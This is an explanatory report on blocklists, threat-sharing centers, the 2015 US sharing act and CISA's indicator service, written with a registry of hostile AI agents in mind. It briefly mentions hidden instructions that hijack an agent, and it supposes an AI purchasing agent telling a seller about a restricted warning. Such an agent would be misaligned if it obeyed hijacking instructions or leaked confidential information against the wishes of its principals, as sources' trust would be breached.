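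These percentages describe the lists in 2007 and 2008, before Spamhaus launched its automated CSS list. CircleID's *Why DNS Blacklists Don't Work for IPv6 Networks* says Spamhaus's lists typically catch more than 80% of incoming spam with a very low error rate. This is a practitioner's round figure and weaker evidence than a measurement, but it gives reason to doubt that the 64% from June 2008 reflects how the lists perform today.

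### When several people share one address

Some of SORBS's mistakes came from listing six of Google's mail servers, which sent a lot of legitimate mail to the network. Sinha and colleagues could not establish why SORBS had listed them, but they found a possible reason. When someone sent a message through Yahoo's or AOL's website, the service recorded the sender's IP address in the message, so a blocklist could list that address. Gmail did not record it, so a blocklist could act against a Gmail spammer only by listing a server that many other people used.

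The same problem affects ordinary internet connections. Many providers use dynamic addressing, which means they regularly give customers new addresses, so someone can receive an address that a spammer used yesterday. Several people can also share one address through network address translation (NAT), in which a router sends all their traffic out under its own address. If one of them sends spam, a blocklist that correctly lists the address can also block the others, who sent none.

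Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, looked for both kinds of address on 151 public blocklists, which covered many kinds of attack as well as spam. They collected the lists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020 and found about 2.2 million addresses on them.

The researchers looked for shared addresses using BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs answer short test messages. Each program uses a numbered port, like an extension on a shared telephone line. If several programs at one address answered at the same time, from different ports and with different identifiers, they concluded that at least that many people were using the address. They found 29,700 shared addresses on the blocklists.

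To find addresses that pass between users, the researchers used logs from RIPE Atlas, a project that places small measuring devices in people's homes and offices. The logs show when a device's address changes. The researchers selected devices that had received at least eight addresses from the same network and whose address changed about once a day. They assumed that the provider reassigned all 256 addresses in the surrounding block the same way, and found 22,700 blocklisted addresses in such blocks.

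About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one that passed between users. These percentages make the problem look larger than it is, since a list with 30,000 entries needs only one such address to count. Each kind made up 1% to 1.5% of all listed addresses. All these figures are minimums, because the BitTorrent method misses any shared address where fewer than two people use BitTorrent, and the devices were mostly in Europe and North America.

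The number of people affected is also a minimum. The researchers detected only two users at 68.5% of the shared addresses, and 78 at the busiest one. Shared addresses stayed on a list for ten days on average, and addresses that passed between users stayed for three. If such an address is reassigned daily, a three-day listing could affect two people after the one who caused it. Some reused addresses were listed for all 44 days of the second observation period, so the true maximum may be longer.

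None of this proves that anyone lost a connection or a message, since a listing does no harm unless someone acts on it. Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators, of whom 85% used blocklists and 59% used them to block traffic directly. Among the 34 who answered questions about address reuse, 76% thought that dynamic addressing made blocklists inaccurate, and 56% said the same of large-scale NAT. The operators volunteered through mailing lists, so these percentages may not hold for the whole profession, but they show that some operators block automatically while knowing that the lists can be wrong about who is using an address.

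The researchers suggest treating reused addresses differently according to the threat. During a flood of traffic meant to knock a website offline, blocking them may be worth the harm to innocent users. For spam, a server can use greylisting, which means temporarily refusing a message and accepting it if the sender tries again later. This delays mail from innocent senders instead of blocking it.

### Evidence from 2025

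Sharing of IP addresses has become more common as IPv4 addresses, the older and shorter kind, have run out. Internet providers now often use carrier-grade NAT, which puts hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, October 2025) reports how such addresses fare at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites.

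They first had to identify the shared addresses, so they collected more than 200,000 known examples, along with 180,000 addresses used by privacy services and nearly 900,000 used by single subscribers. They then trained a machine-learning model to tell these groups apart, mainly by the variety of traffic from each address. The model classified 98% of test cases correctly.

Cloudflare scores every web request for how likely it is to come from a bot, meaning any automated program. On average, bots made 7% of requests from carrier-grade NAT addresses, which many users share, and 13.1% of requests from other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from the shared addresses three times as often.

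The three-to-one ratio concerns web traffic, and customers were not necessarily using blocklists. A website might allow each address 100 requests a minute, which is enough for one household, but 500 households sharing an address could exceed that through normal browsing. The ratio is therefore better evidence of unfairness in counting by address than of errors in any blocklist. Cloudflare's bot scores did not show the same bias. Cloudflare scores each request, so it can distinguish one person's bot from a neighbor's browsing even when both use the same address.

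The harm also falls unevenly across the world. Organizations in North America and Europe received the largest allocations of IPv4 addresses decades ago, and regions that came online later have to share what remains. Giotsas and Fayed found heavy use of carrier-grade NAT, which puts many customers behind one address, in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, with more devices behind each address in Africa than elsewhere. A blocklist can therefore apply the same criteria everywhere and still block more innocent people in poorer countries. If many small businesses sold through agents on one shared platform, a registry that blocklisted the platform's address would also block the businesses that had done nothing wrong.

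### Why IPv6 leads to listing whole ranges

IPv6, the newer addressing system, removes the shortage of addresses but can give a single spammer too many for a blocklist to list individually. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses in total, while an IPv6 provider commonly gives one customer 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion. A spammer who sent a billion messages a second, each from a new address, would need almost 600 years to use them all.

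Listing these addresses one at a time would be useless because the spammer never has to use one twice. Caching would also fail, because a sender with a new address for every message would force a new query to the blocklist each time and fill the cache with records that no one needs again.

Operators therefore have to list ranges of addresses and guess where one customer's range ends and the next begins. Suppose a provider gives each customer 256 blocks of 2<sup>64</sup> addresses. If the operator lists only the block that sent the spam, the spammer can move to a new block 255 times. If the operator instead lists a range of 65,536 blocks, the listing covers 256 customers. If only one of them is a spammer, it wrongly blocks the other 255.

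Blocking a range that exactly matched one customer's allocation would avoid both mistakes, but providers divide their addresses differently and often don't publish how. This also limited the accuracy of Ramanathan and colleagues' IPv4 estimates. Some hosting companies put several customers in one block, so even the smallest range a list would normally use can be too wide.

### Spammers who check the lists

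A public blocklist can also help spammers, who can check whether their own machines are listed. *Revealing Botnet Membership Using DNSBL Counter-Intelligence* (Ramachandran, Feamster and Dagon, 2006) reports that buyers in the criminal market paid more for infected machines that were not on any list. The researchers studied queries to a copy of a well-known blocklist from 17 November to 31 December 2005 to find out whether botnet operators were checking it.

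The researchers needed to distinguish these checks from ordinary mail servers' queries. Most mail servers both send and receive mail, so they look up other machines and other machines look them up. A machine used only for checking makes many queries but is seldom the subject of one. For each machine, the researchers divided the number of addresses it looked up by the number of machines that looked it up, and they treated a high ratio as suspicious. They began with machines known to be infected with Bobax and followed the queries from there.

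Known bots were making the queries, mostly about machines the researchers had not previously identified as infected. The researchers had expected each botnet's operator to check the bots from one central computer. The most active bot looked up 36,875 addresses. The researchers saw no bots looking up themselves, probably because a legitimate mail server has almost no reason to do that, so the query would give the bot away.

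The evidence that the bots were checking other bots is suggestive but weak. The researchers could confirm only 12 of the 36,875 addresses as spammers, using mail that had reached their own spam trap. The trap received only a small part of the world's spam, so many more may have been infected. But some of the queries could have been ordinary lookups by a mail server that shared an address with an infected computer.

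Later malware used the results of blocklist lookups directly. Virus Bulletin's *Kelihos checks machines' IP addresses against DNS blacklists* (2013) describes a botnet that assigned each infected machine a role based on whether its address was on a blocklist, so a listed machine could still be useful to the botnet.

Ramachandran and colleagues noted that botnet operators usually check whether machines are blocklisted before using them, so these queries could reveal new bots before they send any spam. They also suggested giving suspected bots false answers. If a bot looked up a listed machine, the blocklist could reply that it was not listed, and the spammer would waste effort sending mail that other servers would reject. The blocklist could also report an unlisted machine as listed, so that the spammer would not use it.

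But if the operator mistook a real mail server for a bot, false answers could make that server accept spam or reject legitimate mail. Spammers could also detect the false answers by comparing them with several independent lists. The risk of misleading an honest user would be greater for a registry of hostile agents, where a false "not listed" could lead a buyer to pay a known swindler. Requiring an account to use the registry would make unusual query patterns easier to notice, but a swindler could open an account as a buyer and ask about one seller at a time.

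## Information sharing and analysis centers

Spammers can check a public blocklist to see whether they are on it. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) try to avoid alerting attackers in this way by restricting most warnings to their members, usually organizations in one industry. The members also supply many of the warnings, so a center has less to share when they don't report threats.

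### From a presidential directive to industry centers

On 22 May 1998, President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63) on protecting critical systems such as banking, power and telecommunications. Private companies owned most of these systems, so it directed officials to encourage the owners to create information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Members would tell each other about breaches and how to prevent them, and the government would tell them about attacks on its own agencies (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, 2003).

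Financial companies set up one of the first centers, the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC), in 1999. They had good reason to act early, because a criminal who finds a way to steal from one bank will probably try it on the next. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reports that 19 technology companies announced a center for their own industry in January 2001. Other industries followed, and the US government has since proposed an ISAC for AI. But joining and reporting were voluntary, and a review of five early centers found that some had made much more progress than others.

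### One warning, step by step

Suppose criminals lure a bank's customers to a fake login page that installs malware on their computers. Procedures differ between centers, but a warning about the attack would typically travel as follows.

An analyst at the bank sends the center the page's domain name, the malware's hash and a short description. The center's staff know which bank sent the report, but before anyone else sees it, they remove the bank's name, customers' details and the names of the bank's internal machines. This can take some care because, for example, a screenshot of the fake page may show the bank's logo.

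The staff then check the report and compare it with others. If another bank reported the same domain a day earlier, the warning becomes more credible. Because the staff know who sent each report, they can confirm that the two came from different members while hiding both names from everyone else. A registry of hostile agents that required a second report from a different buyer could likewise confirm that the buyers were different without revealing their names to others.

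Finally, the center sends its members an alert with the domain, the hash and advice on what to do. Members block the domain and search their own systems for the malware. Any member that finds it can report back, perhaps with a second domain that the first bank never saw.

The alert carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which tells recipients how far they may pass it on. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the protocol. The current version dates from 2022 and has these labels:

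| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gave it, such as the people in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organization, and its clients, who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other security teams, but not the public |
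| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender. The bank might mark a report of its own losses red and the fake domain green. A stricter label protects the sender better but keeps the warning from more of the people who could use it.

The labels rely on trust, since they can't stop a recipient from forwarding a message. When that trust fails, a company may stop sharing. Gal-Or and Ghose report that in January 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, cut ties with CERT, a federally funded center that publishes security alerts, after accusing it of passing the company's vulnerability reports to potential competitors. An AI agent could break the rules without anyone intending it to. For example, if it refused a purchase because of an amber warning and told the seller why, it would disclose the warning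 to the party it was about.

### Free-riding as a game

Suppose a center has 100 members, each with one incident to report. A report costs its sender $400 in staff time and saves each of the other 99 members $50, or $4,950 in total. The sender gets none of this benefit. The table shows how one member fares.

| | The other 99 report | Nobody else reports |
|---|---|---|
| The member reports | gains $4,550 | loses $400 |
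| The member stays silent | gains $4,950 | $0 |

Each member is $400 better off staying silent, whatever the others do. If all 100 members reason this way, nobody reports and each misses out on $4,550. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Gordon and colleagues identify a subtler reason why firms withhold information, which would remain even if reports cost nothing to send. In their model, two firms each decide how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. In the simplest version, if firm B shares half of its knowledge, each dollar B spends gives firm A as much protection as 50 cents of A's own spending.

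Suppose firms A and B would each spend $100,000 alone. If both share half of their knowledge, each can spend about $67,000 and be just as safe, because it gets about $33,000 worth of protection from the other. If A stops sharing but B still shares half, B gets no help and spends the full $100,000, which gives A $50,000 worth of protection. A then needs to spend only $50,000, about $17,000 less than when both shared. B has the same incentive to stop sharing, and if both stop, each is back to spending $100,000.

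In the model, firms share information only if someone enforces sharing or changes their incentives. If a center could enforce sharing at no cost, both firms would always be better off, though not always safer. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own security spending by about 8%, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose from the extra risk.

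Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey as evidence that real companies lacked incentives to report security incidents. About 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after an incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. The survey is weak evidence about free-riding among ISAC members, since many of the companies may not have belonged to one.

They propose charging each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, then refunding a fixed amount equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. In the example with 100 members, withholding a report would add $4,950 to a member's charge, so spending $400 on the report would be cheaper. But the scheme is hardly realistic, because the center would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affected its risk of a breach.

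Paying for reports would be simpler. A levy of about $4.04 on each of the other 99 members would cover the sender's $400, and each would still gain about $46. However, the center would have to check that reports were useful, or members could earn money by sending worthless ones. Gordon and colleagues warn that badly designed incentives could even encourage breaches.

### When rivals gain from sharing

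Gordon and colleagues assume that one firm's breach has no effect on the other's sales. Gal-Or and Ghose drop this assumption and model two firms that sell competing products. Each firm decides how much information to share and how much to spend on security, then sets its prices. A firm that reports a breach risks a leak that could scare its customers away. But the information it shares may also make customers more confident in its rival's product. The rival can then charge more, which lets the first firm raise its own prices without losing as many customers.

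If sharing increases demand for the rival's product in this way, firms in the model share some information, but never all of it because of the risk of leaks. If sharing reduces that demand, they share none. Firms share more when their products are close substitutes, since they then gain more from avoiding a price war. Larger firms also share more because a given improvement in security affects more of their sales.

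Gal-Or and Ghose's prediction that firms will share some information depends partly on their assumption that the benefit of the first small amount of sharing outweighs the harm from leaks. That may not be true of a company that has just suffered an embarrassing breach. The incentive to share also weakens if the cost of security rises with each unit sold, because shared information then lowers the rival's costs and lets it cut its prices. Even under favorable assumptions, the firms share less than would be best for society because they don't fully account for the benefits to their rivals and customers.

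In the game above, a member would report if doing so brought it more than $400 in other benefits. A bank might gain that much if its warning stopped a wave of fraud that would have put people off online banking altogether. Companies that offer AI purchasing agents could share a similar interest, since stories of swindled agents might discourage people from using any such agent. But a company whose agents resisted a swindle better than its competitors' might prefer to withhold its warning and advertise that its agents are safer.

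### Does reciprocity solve the problem?

These models cover a single round of decisions, whereas members of a center may deal with each other for years. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) finds that in a single round, no firm discloses anything, regardless of how many firms there are. Over many rounds, a member may have a reason to report so that others will report later.

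Suppose the 100 members agree to stop reporting for good if anyone fails to report. A member that stays silent saves $400 once but loses $4,550 in every later round. It does better by reporting as long as it values a dollar in the next round at 8 cents or more today ($400 divided by $4,950). In a group of ten, a report saves the other nine only $450 in total, so the threshold is 89 cents. In a group of nine, a report saves the others $400, which only covers its cost.

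Small groups have an advantage because people notice who contributes. If ten security chiefs meet every month, they will probably learn that one of them had a serious breach and said nothing. In a center with 100 members, the others may not be able to tell whether a silent member hid a breach or simply had no incidents. Large groups would therefore find cooperation easier if everyone could see who reported. The threat of the agreed punishment is also hard to believe in a large group, since 99 companies would have to give up useful warnings to punish one.

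Anonymity makes reciprocity even harder, because members can't return a favor if they don't know who did it. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016) describes work by Naghizadeh and Liu on what firms need to observe. They use folk theorems, which show when repeated dealings can sustain cooperation, and consider both what each firm observes privately and what everyone can see. A center could help by publishing how many useful reports each member sent that year, without revealing which ones.

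There is little evidence from real groups. Gordon and colleagues mention regional round tables where a few chief security officers meet regularly. They acknowledge that personal relationships lead to informal sharing, which they call useful but "unpredictable and ephemeral". *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) identifies 12 studies that apply game theory to threat sharing, some with a trusted third party that collects and anonymizes the reports. Such models can show that cooperation is possible, but not how often it happens. One way to test the strength of these relationships is to remove another reason for sharing and see whether members continue. The US Congress has twice removed such a reason by letting a law expire.

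### The 2015 sharing act

A company that reports an attack may worry that a customer will sue it over the data it shared, or that regulators will accuse it of colluding with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat information with each other or with the government in the ways it authorizes. It also exempts the information from federal and state disclosure laws, so a journalist can't obtain a company's report through a freedom-of-information request. In return, companies must remove personal information before they share.

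The act lowers the cost of a report without giving the sender any new benefit. Suppose a lawyer's review would add $300 to the $400 in the example. Legal protection might save the $300, but a purely selfish member would still stay silent. The protection matters more to members already inclined to share.

It is also unclear how much of a hostile-agent registry the act would cover, since it doesn't specifically address AI. Hidden instructions that hijack an agent look much like the technical threats the act was written for. But a report about a seller who takes payment and never ships the goods probably falls outside the act, because that is ordinary fraud.

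Congress limited the act to ten years and let it expire on 30 September 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), citing guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports that the act's protections were not in force from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended the act to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law extended it again, to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

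A longer extension has support in both parties. In July, the House passed a version of the annual defense bill that would renew the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. But MeriTalk reports that a vote to begin debate on the Senate's defense bill failed 50–46, after Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the bill's cost. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, has also blocked a long-term renewal. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he wants the act to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

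By early December, negotiators were considering whether to attach the defense bill to another stopgap funding bill (Jewish Insider, *So much to do, so little time*, 2026). The Senate majority leader took the first procedural step on 3 December (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). The leaders had not yet released the text, so the act was still due to expire on 11 December.

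### Did sharing fall when the law lapsed?

Sharing slowed but did not collapse during the first lapse, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), an article from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to make the act permanent. The chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the healthcare industry's center, reported that companies were less willing to share with the government and that less information seemed to be coming back. A senior director at a software trade association said that companies involved lawyers more often before sharing anything.

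Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension of the act, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. Daniel wants Congress to renew the act, so he has little reason to play down the damage.

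These are impressions rather than measurements. The first lapse also coincided with a government shutdown, which could itself explain why federal agencies shared less information. Daniel attributed a longer decline in CISA's alerts to cuts in staff and funding. The second lapse lasted only three days, probably too short for anyone to notice a difference. Counts of members' reports before, during and after the first lapse would be far more informative.

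The accounts do not contradict each other. Companies that already trusted one another may have kept sharing while newcomers held back, as one would expect if reciprocity sustains sharing. But companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections soon. One Senate bill would have applied them retroactively to the lapse. In either case, legal doubts could do more harm to a new registry, whose members would have no established relationships to rely on. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, said uncertainty about liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

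Companies have lost another legal protection. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used to run a council where industry and government could discuss threats, under rules that protected participants from liability. DHS dismantled the council and, 15 months later, replaced it with one called ANCHOR-CI that lacks this protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Health-ISAC's security chief objected that legal risks stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

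### When one payer withdraws

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments, including many small towns with no security staff. In 2010 DHS made it their main source of threat monitoring and warnings, and it came to depend heavily on federal money. DHS suspended that funding in 2025, saying it was moving to a "new model" of support. In a letter published by Senate Democrats (2026), their leader, Chuck Schumer, noted that Congress had mandated the funding and argued that DHS had chosen the worst possible time to suspend it, because advanced AI was about to make hacking much easier. Schumer is a political opponent of the administration, but his objection shows that even money required by Congress may not be secure.

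Federal funding had solved one part of the free-riding problem, because a town could receive warnings for free, whatever its budget. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, has since turned to membership fees. Fees make the center less dependent on a single decision in Washington. If 100 members pay equal amounts, losing one costs the center only 1% of its income. But the towns least able to pay often need the most help, and when a town leaves, the center may also lose that town's reports. An attacker could then test a new method there without alerting the remaining members.

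A registry of hostile agents would face the same choice if one AI company or government agency offered to pay for everything. Free access would attract more users and more reports, but the registry could lose all its income at once. If its operator could no longer afford staff but left the servers running, agents would keep consulting a list with no new entries, and new hostile agents would appear to have clean records. A reserve covering several months of costs would give the operator time to find other funding or warn users before closing.

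## Voluntary and required contributions: Automated Indicator Sharing and the Cyber Threat Alliance

A town that cannot afford a sharing center's fees can still use Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free federal service that CISA has run since 2016. AIS participants need not contribute anything, but the Cyber Threat Alliance requires its member security companies to contribute.

### How an indicator travels through AIS

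Suppose a software company finds that malware on its network is receiving commands from a particular IP address. The company's security software records the address in a standard file format called STIX and sends the file to CISA. An automated check looks for personal information, such as an employee's name. If it finds any, an analyst deletes whatever doesn't directly concern the threat. CISA also removes the company's name.

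Since March 2022, CISA has been able to attach an "opinion score" to a report, which shows whether CISA's other sources support it. Other participants' software then collects the report and can block the address listed in it without anyone reading the report.

Some indicators start as classified intelligence. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), analysts remove the classified parts and enter the rest by hand, but the background may stay classified. A recipient may therefore get an address with no explanation of what is wrong with it.

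CISA distributes indicators through three collections. The table gives their sizes, as reported in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The figures also include defensive measures, such as rules for detecting specific malware.

| Collection | Who can receive it | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Federal agencies that sign a sharing agreement | 524,899 | 5,319,753 |
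| Public | All participants | 513,915 | 4,955,678 |
| Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program | Companies and other non-federal bodies that sign a separate agreement | 13,782 | 6,151 |

CISA's yearly totals add the three collections together, so they probably count many indicators twice. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) notes that in 2017 and 2018 the federal feed repeated everything CISA shared with private participants. If that was still true in 2024, the 10.3 million total included only about 5.3 million different indicators.

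### Dependence on one contributor

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

In 2021 one federal agency supplied about 9 million of the 9.9 million indicators. It stopped supplying them in 2022, and the total fell by 92%. Everyone else's contributions hardly changed, going from roughly 0.9 million to 0.8 million.

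There are two accounts of why the agency stopped. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, which covers the inspectors' 2024 audit, cites unspecified security concerns about moving information from the agency's system to AIS. SANS, a security training organization, says a defense law required a handover from one federal body to another, which shared only 16,697 indicators in 2022. Both accounts could be true if the new body had the security concerns, but neither names the agencies.

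The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and added more than 4 million indicators to both the federal and public collections. It supplied 83% of the federal collection and 89% of the public one. Without it, the public collection would have held about 545,000 indicators, slightly more than the 514,000 it held the year before.

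The platform passes on data from its own customers, so its indicators may reflect what many organizations saw and be broader than the 89% suggests. The supply still depends on one company's decision to stay. The DHS Office of Inspector General warned CISA about relying too heavily on the platform.

The number of participants halved in 2021, while the number of indicators fell by only 18%. The inspectors blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. CISA also paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and The Record reports that one major organization learned of AIS only through its own research. The pause may have reduced participation further, but it came too late to explain the fall in 2021.

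Participant counts also understate how many organizations AIS reaches. CyberScoop points out that some participants are industry sharing centers that may include hundreds of organizations, so losing one center could matter more than losing 20 small companies. Some federal agencies also get the data through another CISA service.

Even the total number of indicators shared through AIS is uncertain. When the DHS Office of Inspector General tried to verify the figures for 2019 and 2020, it found that CISA's staff could not access the databases directly and had to ask contractors to query them. CISA had shut down its reporting dashboard in 2018 for lack of staff. Its employees gave the inspectors two conflicting diagrams of how data moved through the archive, and they could not say how many different indicators AIS had shared.

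### Why so few participants contributed

In 2017, only 2 of the 188 participants sent CISA any indicators through AIS. In 2018, 9 of 252 did, or less than 4%. The DHS Office of Inspector General considered this low rate of sharing the main obstacle to better information.

Some participants who look like free riders in these figures may have been unable to contribute. Smaller agencies and companies told the inspectors that they could email a report but lacked the staff and software to turn their findings into files that AIS could accept. Others told CISA that they had nothing original to offer.

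A few agencies were able to contribute and willing to share with American companies, but objected to sharing through the public collection because it has foreign participants. The legal protections in the 2015 sharing act do not address this objection or a lack of staff.

CISA was also poorly equipped to help participants, who asked for training in how to use the indicators and send information back. AIS had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018, and its manager spent only half her time on the program in the first year and a fifth in the second.

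### Complaints about quality

A security team can't tell from an IP address alone whether the machine was controlling malware last night or sent spam two years ago. The team needs to know this to decide whether to block the address, watch it or ignore it. For the 2020 audit, inspectors asked 17 participants about AIS, and 11 said the indicators lacked this kind of background. Six had to add information from other sources. Five participants, four of them federal agencies, called AIS effective or helpful.

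Two years later, most of the eight organizations that inspectors interviewed had the same complaint. They also reported false positives, including harmless entries in the public feed. CISA responded by improving its allowlist, which stops known good addresses and files from being shared. The inspectors warned that indicators without context could lead participants to block legitimate traffic.

The 2025 audit seems more favorable. Participants who spoke to the inspectors described AIS as useful and effective, but only 10 of the 135 participants asked for their views replied, all of them private organizations. Those who rely on a service are probably more willing to answer questions about it than those who ignore it. AIS may well have improved after the 2022 upgrade, which added the opinion score and more room for background, but ten replies are too few to establish that.

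The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) shows that federal departments were still complaining about AIS in 2023 and 2024. The Commerce Department reported that many AIS indicators lacked enough information to show whether they were still relevant, and the department used other companies' software to fill the gaps. The Treasury's security operations center chose not to connect to AIS and instead received CISA's indicators through AlienVault, a service that combines data from many sources.

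The Treasury center also said that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active, though another Treasury office was satisfied with the timing. The DHS inspectors examined 17 unclassified indicators from each year and judged that CISA had shared them on time. The joint report defines timely sharing as sharing in real time or as quickly as operationally possible. By that standard, an indicator that CISA forwards within seconds is on time even if the attack ended a month earlier. A registry of hostile agents should therefore record both when the fraud happened and when the report arrived.

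More indicators would not solve these problems. CISA officials told the inspectors that participants struggled less with the number of indicators than with finding ones relevant to their industry. AIS doesn't offer collections for individual industries, and some security equipment can store only a limited number of entries. A hospital might get more protection from 1,000 current indicators of attacks on hospitals than from 5 million that it can't sort.

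### What the audits measured

In an undated article, SANS criticized the 2024 audit for measuring how much data passed through AIS but not whether that data prevented any attacks. SANS also objected that the inspectors treated AIS as CISA's only way to quickly share threat information with companies, when CISA had several others, including its catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. But the author conceded that the inspectors had answered the narrow question they set themselves and that the fall in volume was hard to dispute.

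The first objection is sound, because nobody showed that the 9 million indicators lost in 2022 had been stopping attacks. Both that loss and the tenfold rise in 2024 may have had little effect on security. According to MeriTalk, a joint report by several inspectors general concluded that federal sharing of threat information improved during 2021 and 2022, although AIS's volume collapsed in those years. Agencies also share by email, through websites and in meetings, so both findings could be correct.

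SANS has no measure of AIS's effect either. Participants could help measure it by recording each attack they blocked because of an AIS indicator and whether another source had already warned them. Without such a measure, CISA will struggle to decide whether AIS is worth about $1 million a month. That comes to roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024, though this overstates the cost per organization because sharing centers pass the data on to others.

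The inspectors recommended in 2025 that CISA weigh these costs and benefits and decide whether to keep AIS if the 2015 sharing act expired. CISA agreed, said it had no immediate plans to end the service, and promised to complete its evaluation by 30 June 2026. It does not appear to have published the result. CISA had planned to present the findings to its leaders if Congress did not renew the act. Congress has passed several short extensions, so CISA may not have decided.

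CISA's *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* describes plans to modernize AIS while introducing a new platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, that would combine information from the agency's partners with commercial feeds. HigherGov's *Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES) Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence (CTI) Platform* lists a forecast contract worth $50–100 million, with an award expected in April 2026. The forecast doesn't show whether CISA awarded the contract.

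The defense bill that the House passed would require the government to maintain a way to share indicators in real time, MeriTalk reports. This would make AIS or a successor more likely to last, but sharing would remain voluntary, so the service could still have very few contributors.

### Requiring members to contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance scores what its members submit and requires each to reach a minimum score. In the earlier example of a center with 100 members, a member saved $400 by not reporting. If that member also lost the others' warnings, worth $4,950, it would clearly be better off reporting. The rule works only if the alliance is willing to exclude a member that falls short, even a large one whose fees or reputation it values.

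How a group scores contributions affects what its members share. If it requires 1,000 indicators a week and counts them all equally, the easiest way to comply is to send 1,000 addresses straight from an automated scanner. Suppose it instead requires 1,000 points a week, and gives one point for an address alone and ten for an address with the date, the malware involved and the machine's role in the attack. A member could then comply with 100 well-documented indicators. Recipients would get 90% fewer indicators, but they would also get the background that AIS participants said they lacked.

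A scoring system can't ensure that members share their most useful information. A member could copy the same vague description into every entry to earn the extra points, so the group would have to check at least a sample. A security company could also meet the minimum with routine findings and save its best discoveries for its own customers.

Brown (2026) describes the alliance in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*. He works for a member, Trinity Cyber, which inspects its customers' internet traffic for attacks. The company contributes several thousand indicators to the alliance each week and receives other members' indicators in return. At 5,000 a week, it would supply 260,000 a year, about half the number in AIS's entire public collection in 2023. Members also share some of their research before publishing it, through a program called Early Share. The research can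 explain how an attack works and give other analysts time to look for it on their own networks.

Brown argues that an indicator becomes valuable when another team connects it with something it has seen itself. That is plausible in a group of companies with analysts to make those connections. But his evidence is the experience of one member, Trinity Cyber, which has a seat on the alliance's steering committee, and it was published on the alliance's own website. He gives no figures for attacks prevented or for false positives. The 2015 sharing act required inspectors to review the government's sharing, including AIS, every two years, but it did not require reviews of the alliance. AIS may therefore look worse partly because outsiders have examined it more closely.

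A contribution rule also keeps out organizations that have little to offer. A small town or a rural hospital may have no one who can identify an attack, let alone document 100 of them a week. Such an organization could still benefit by buying a security product from an alliance member. AIS will accept it for free, though it may not have the staff to use what it receives.

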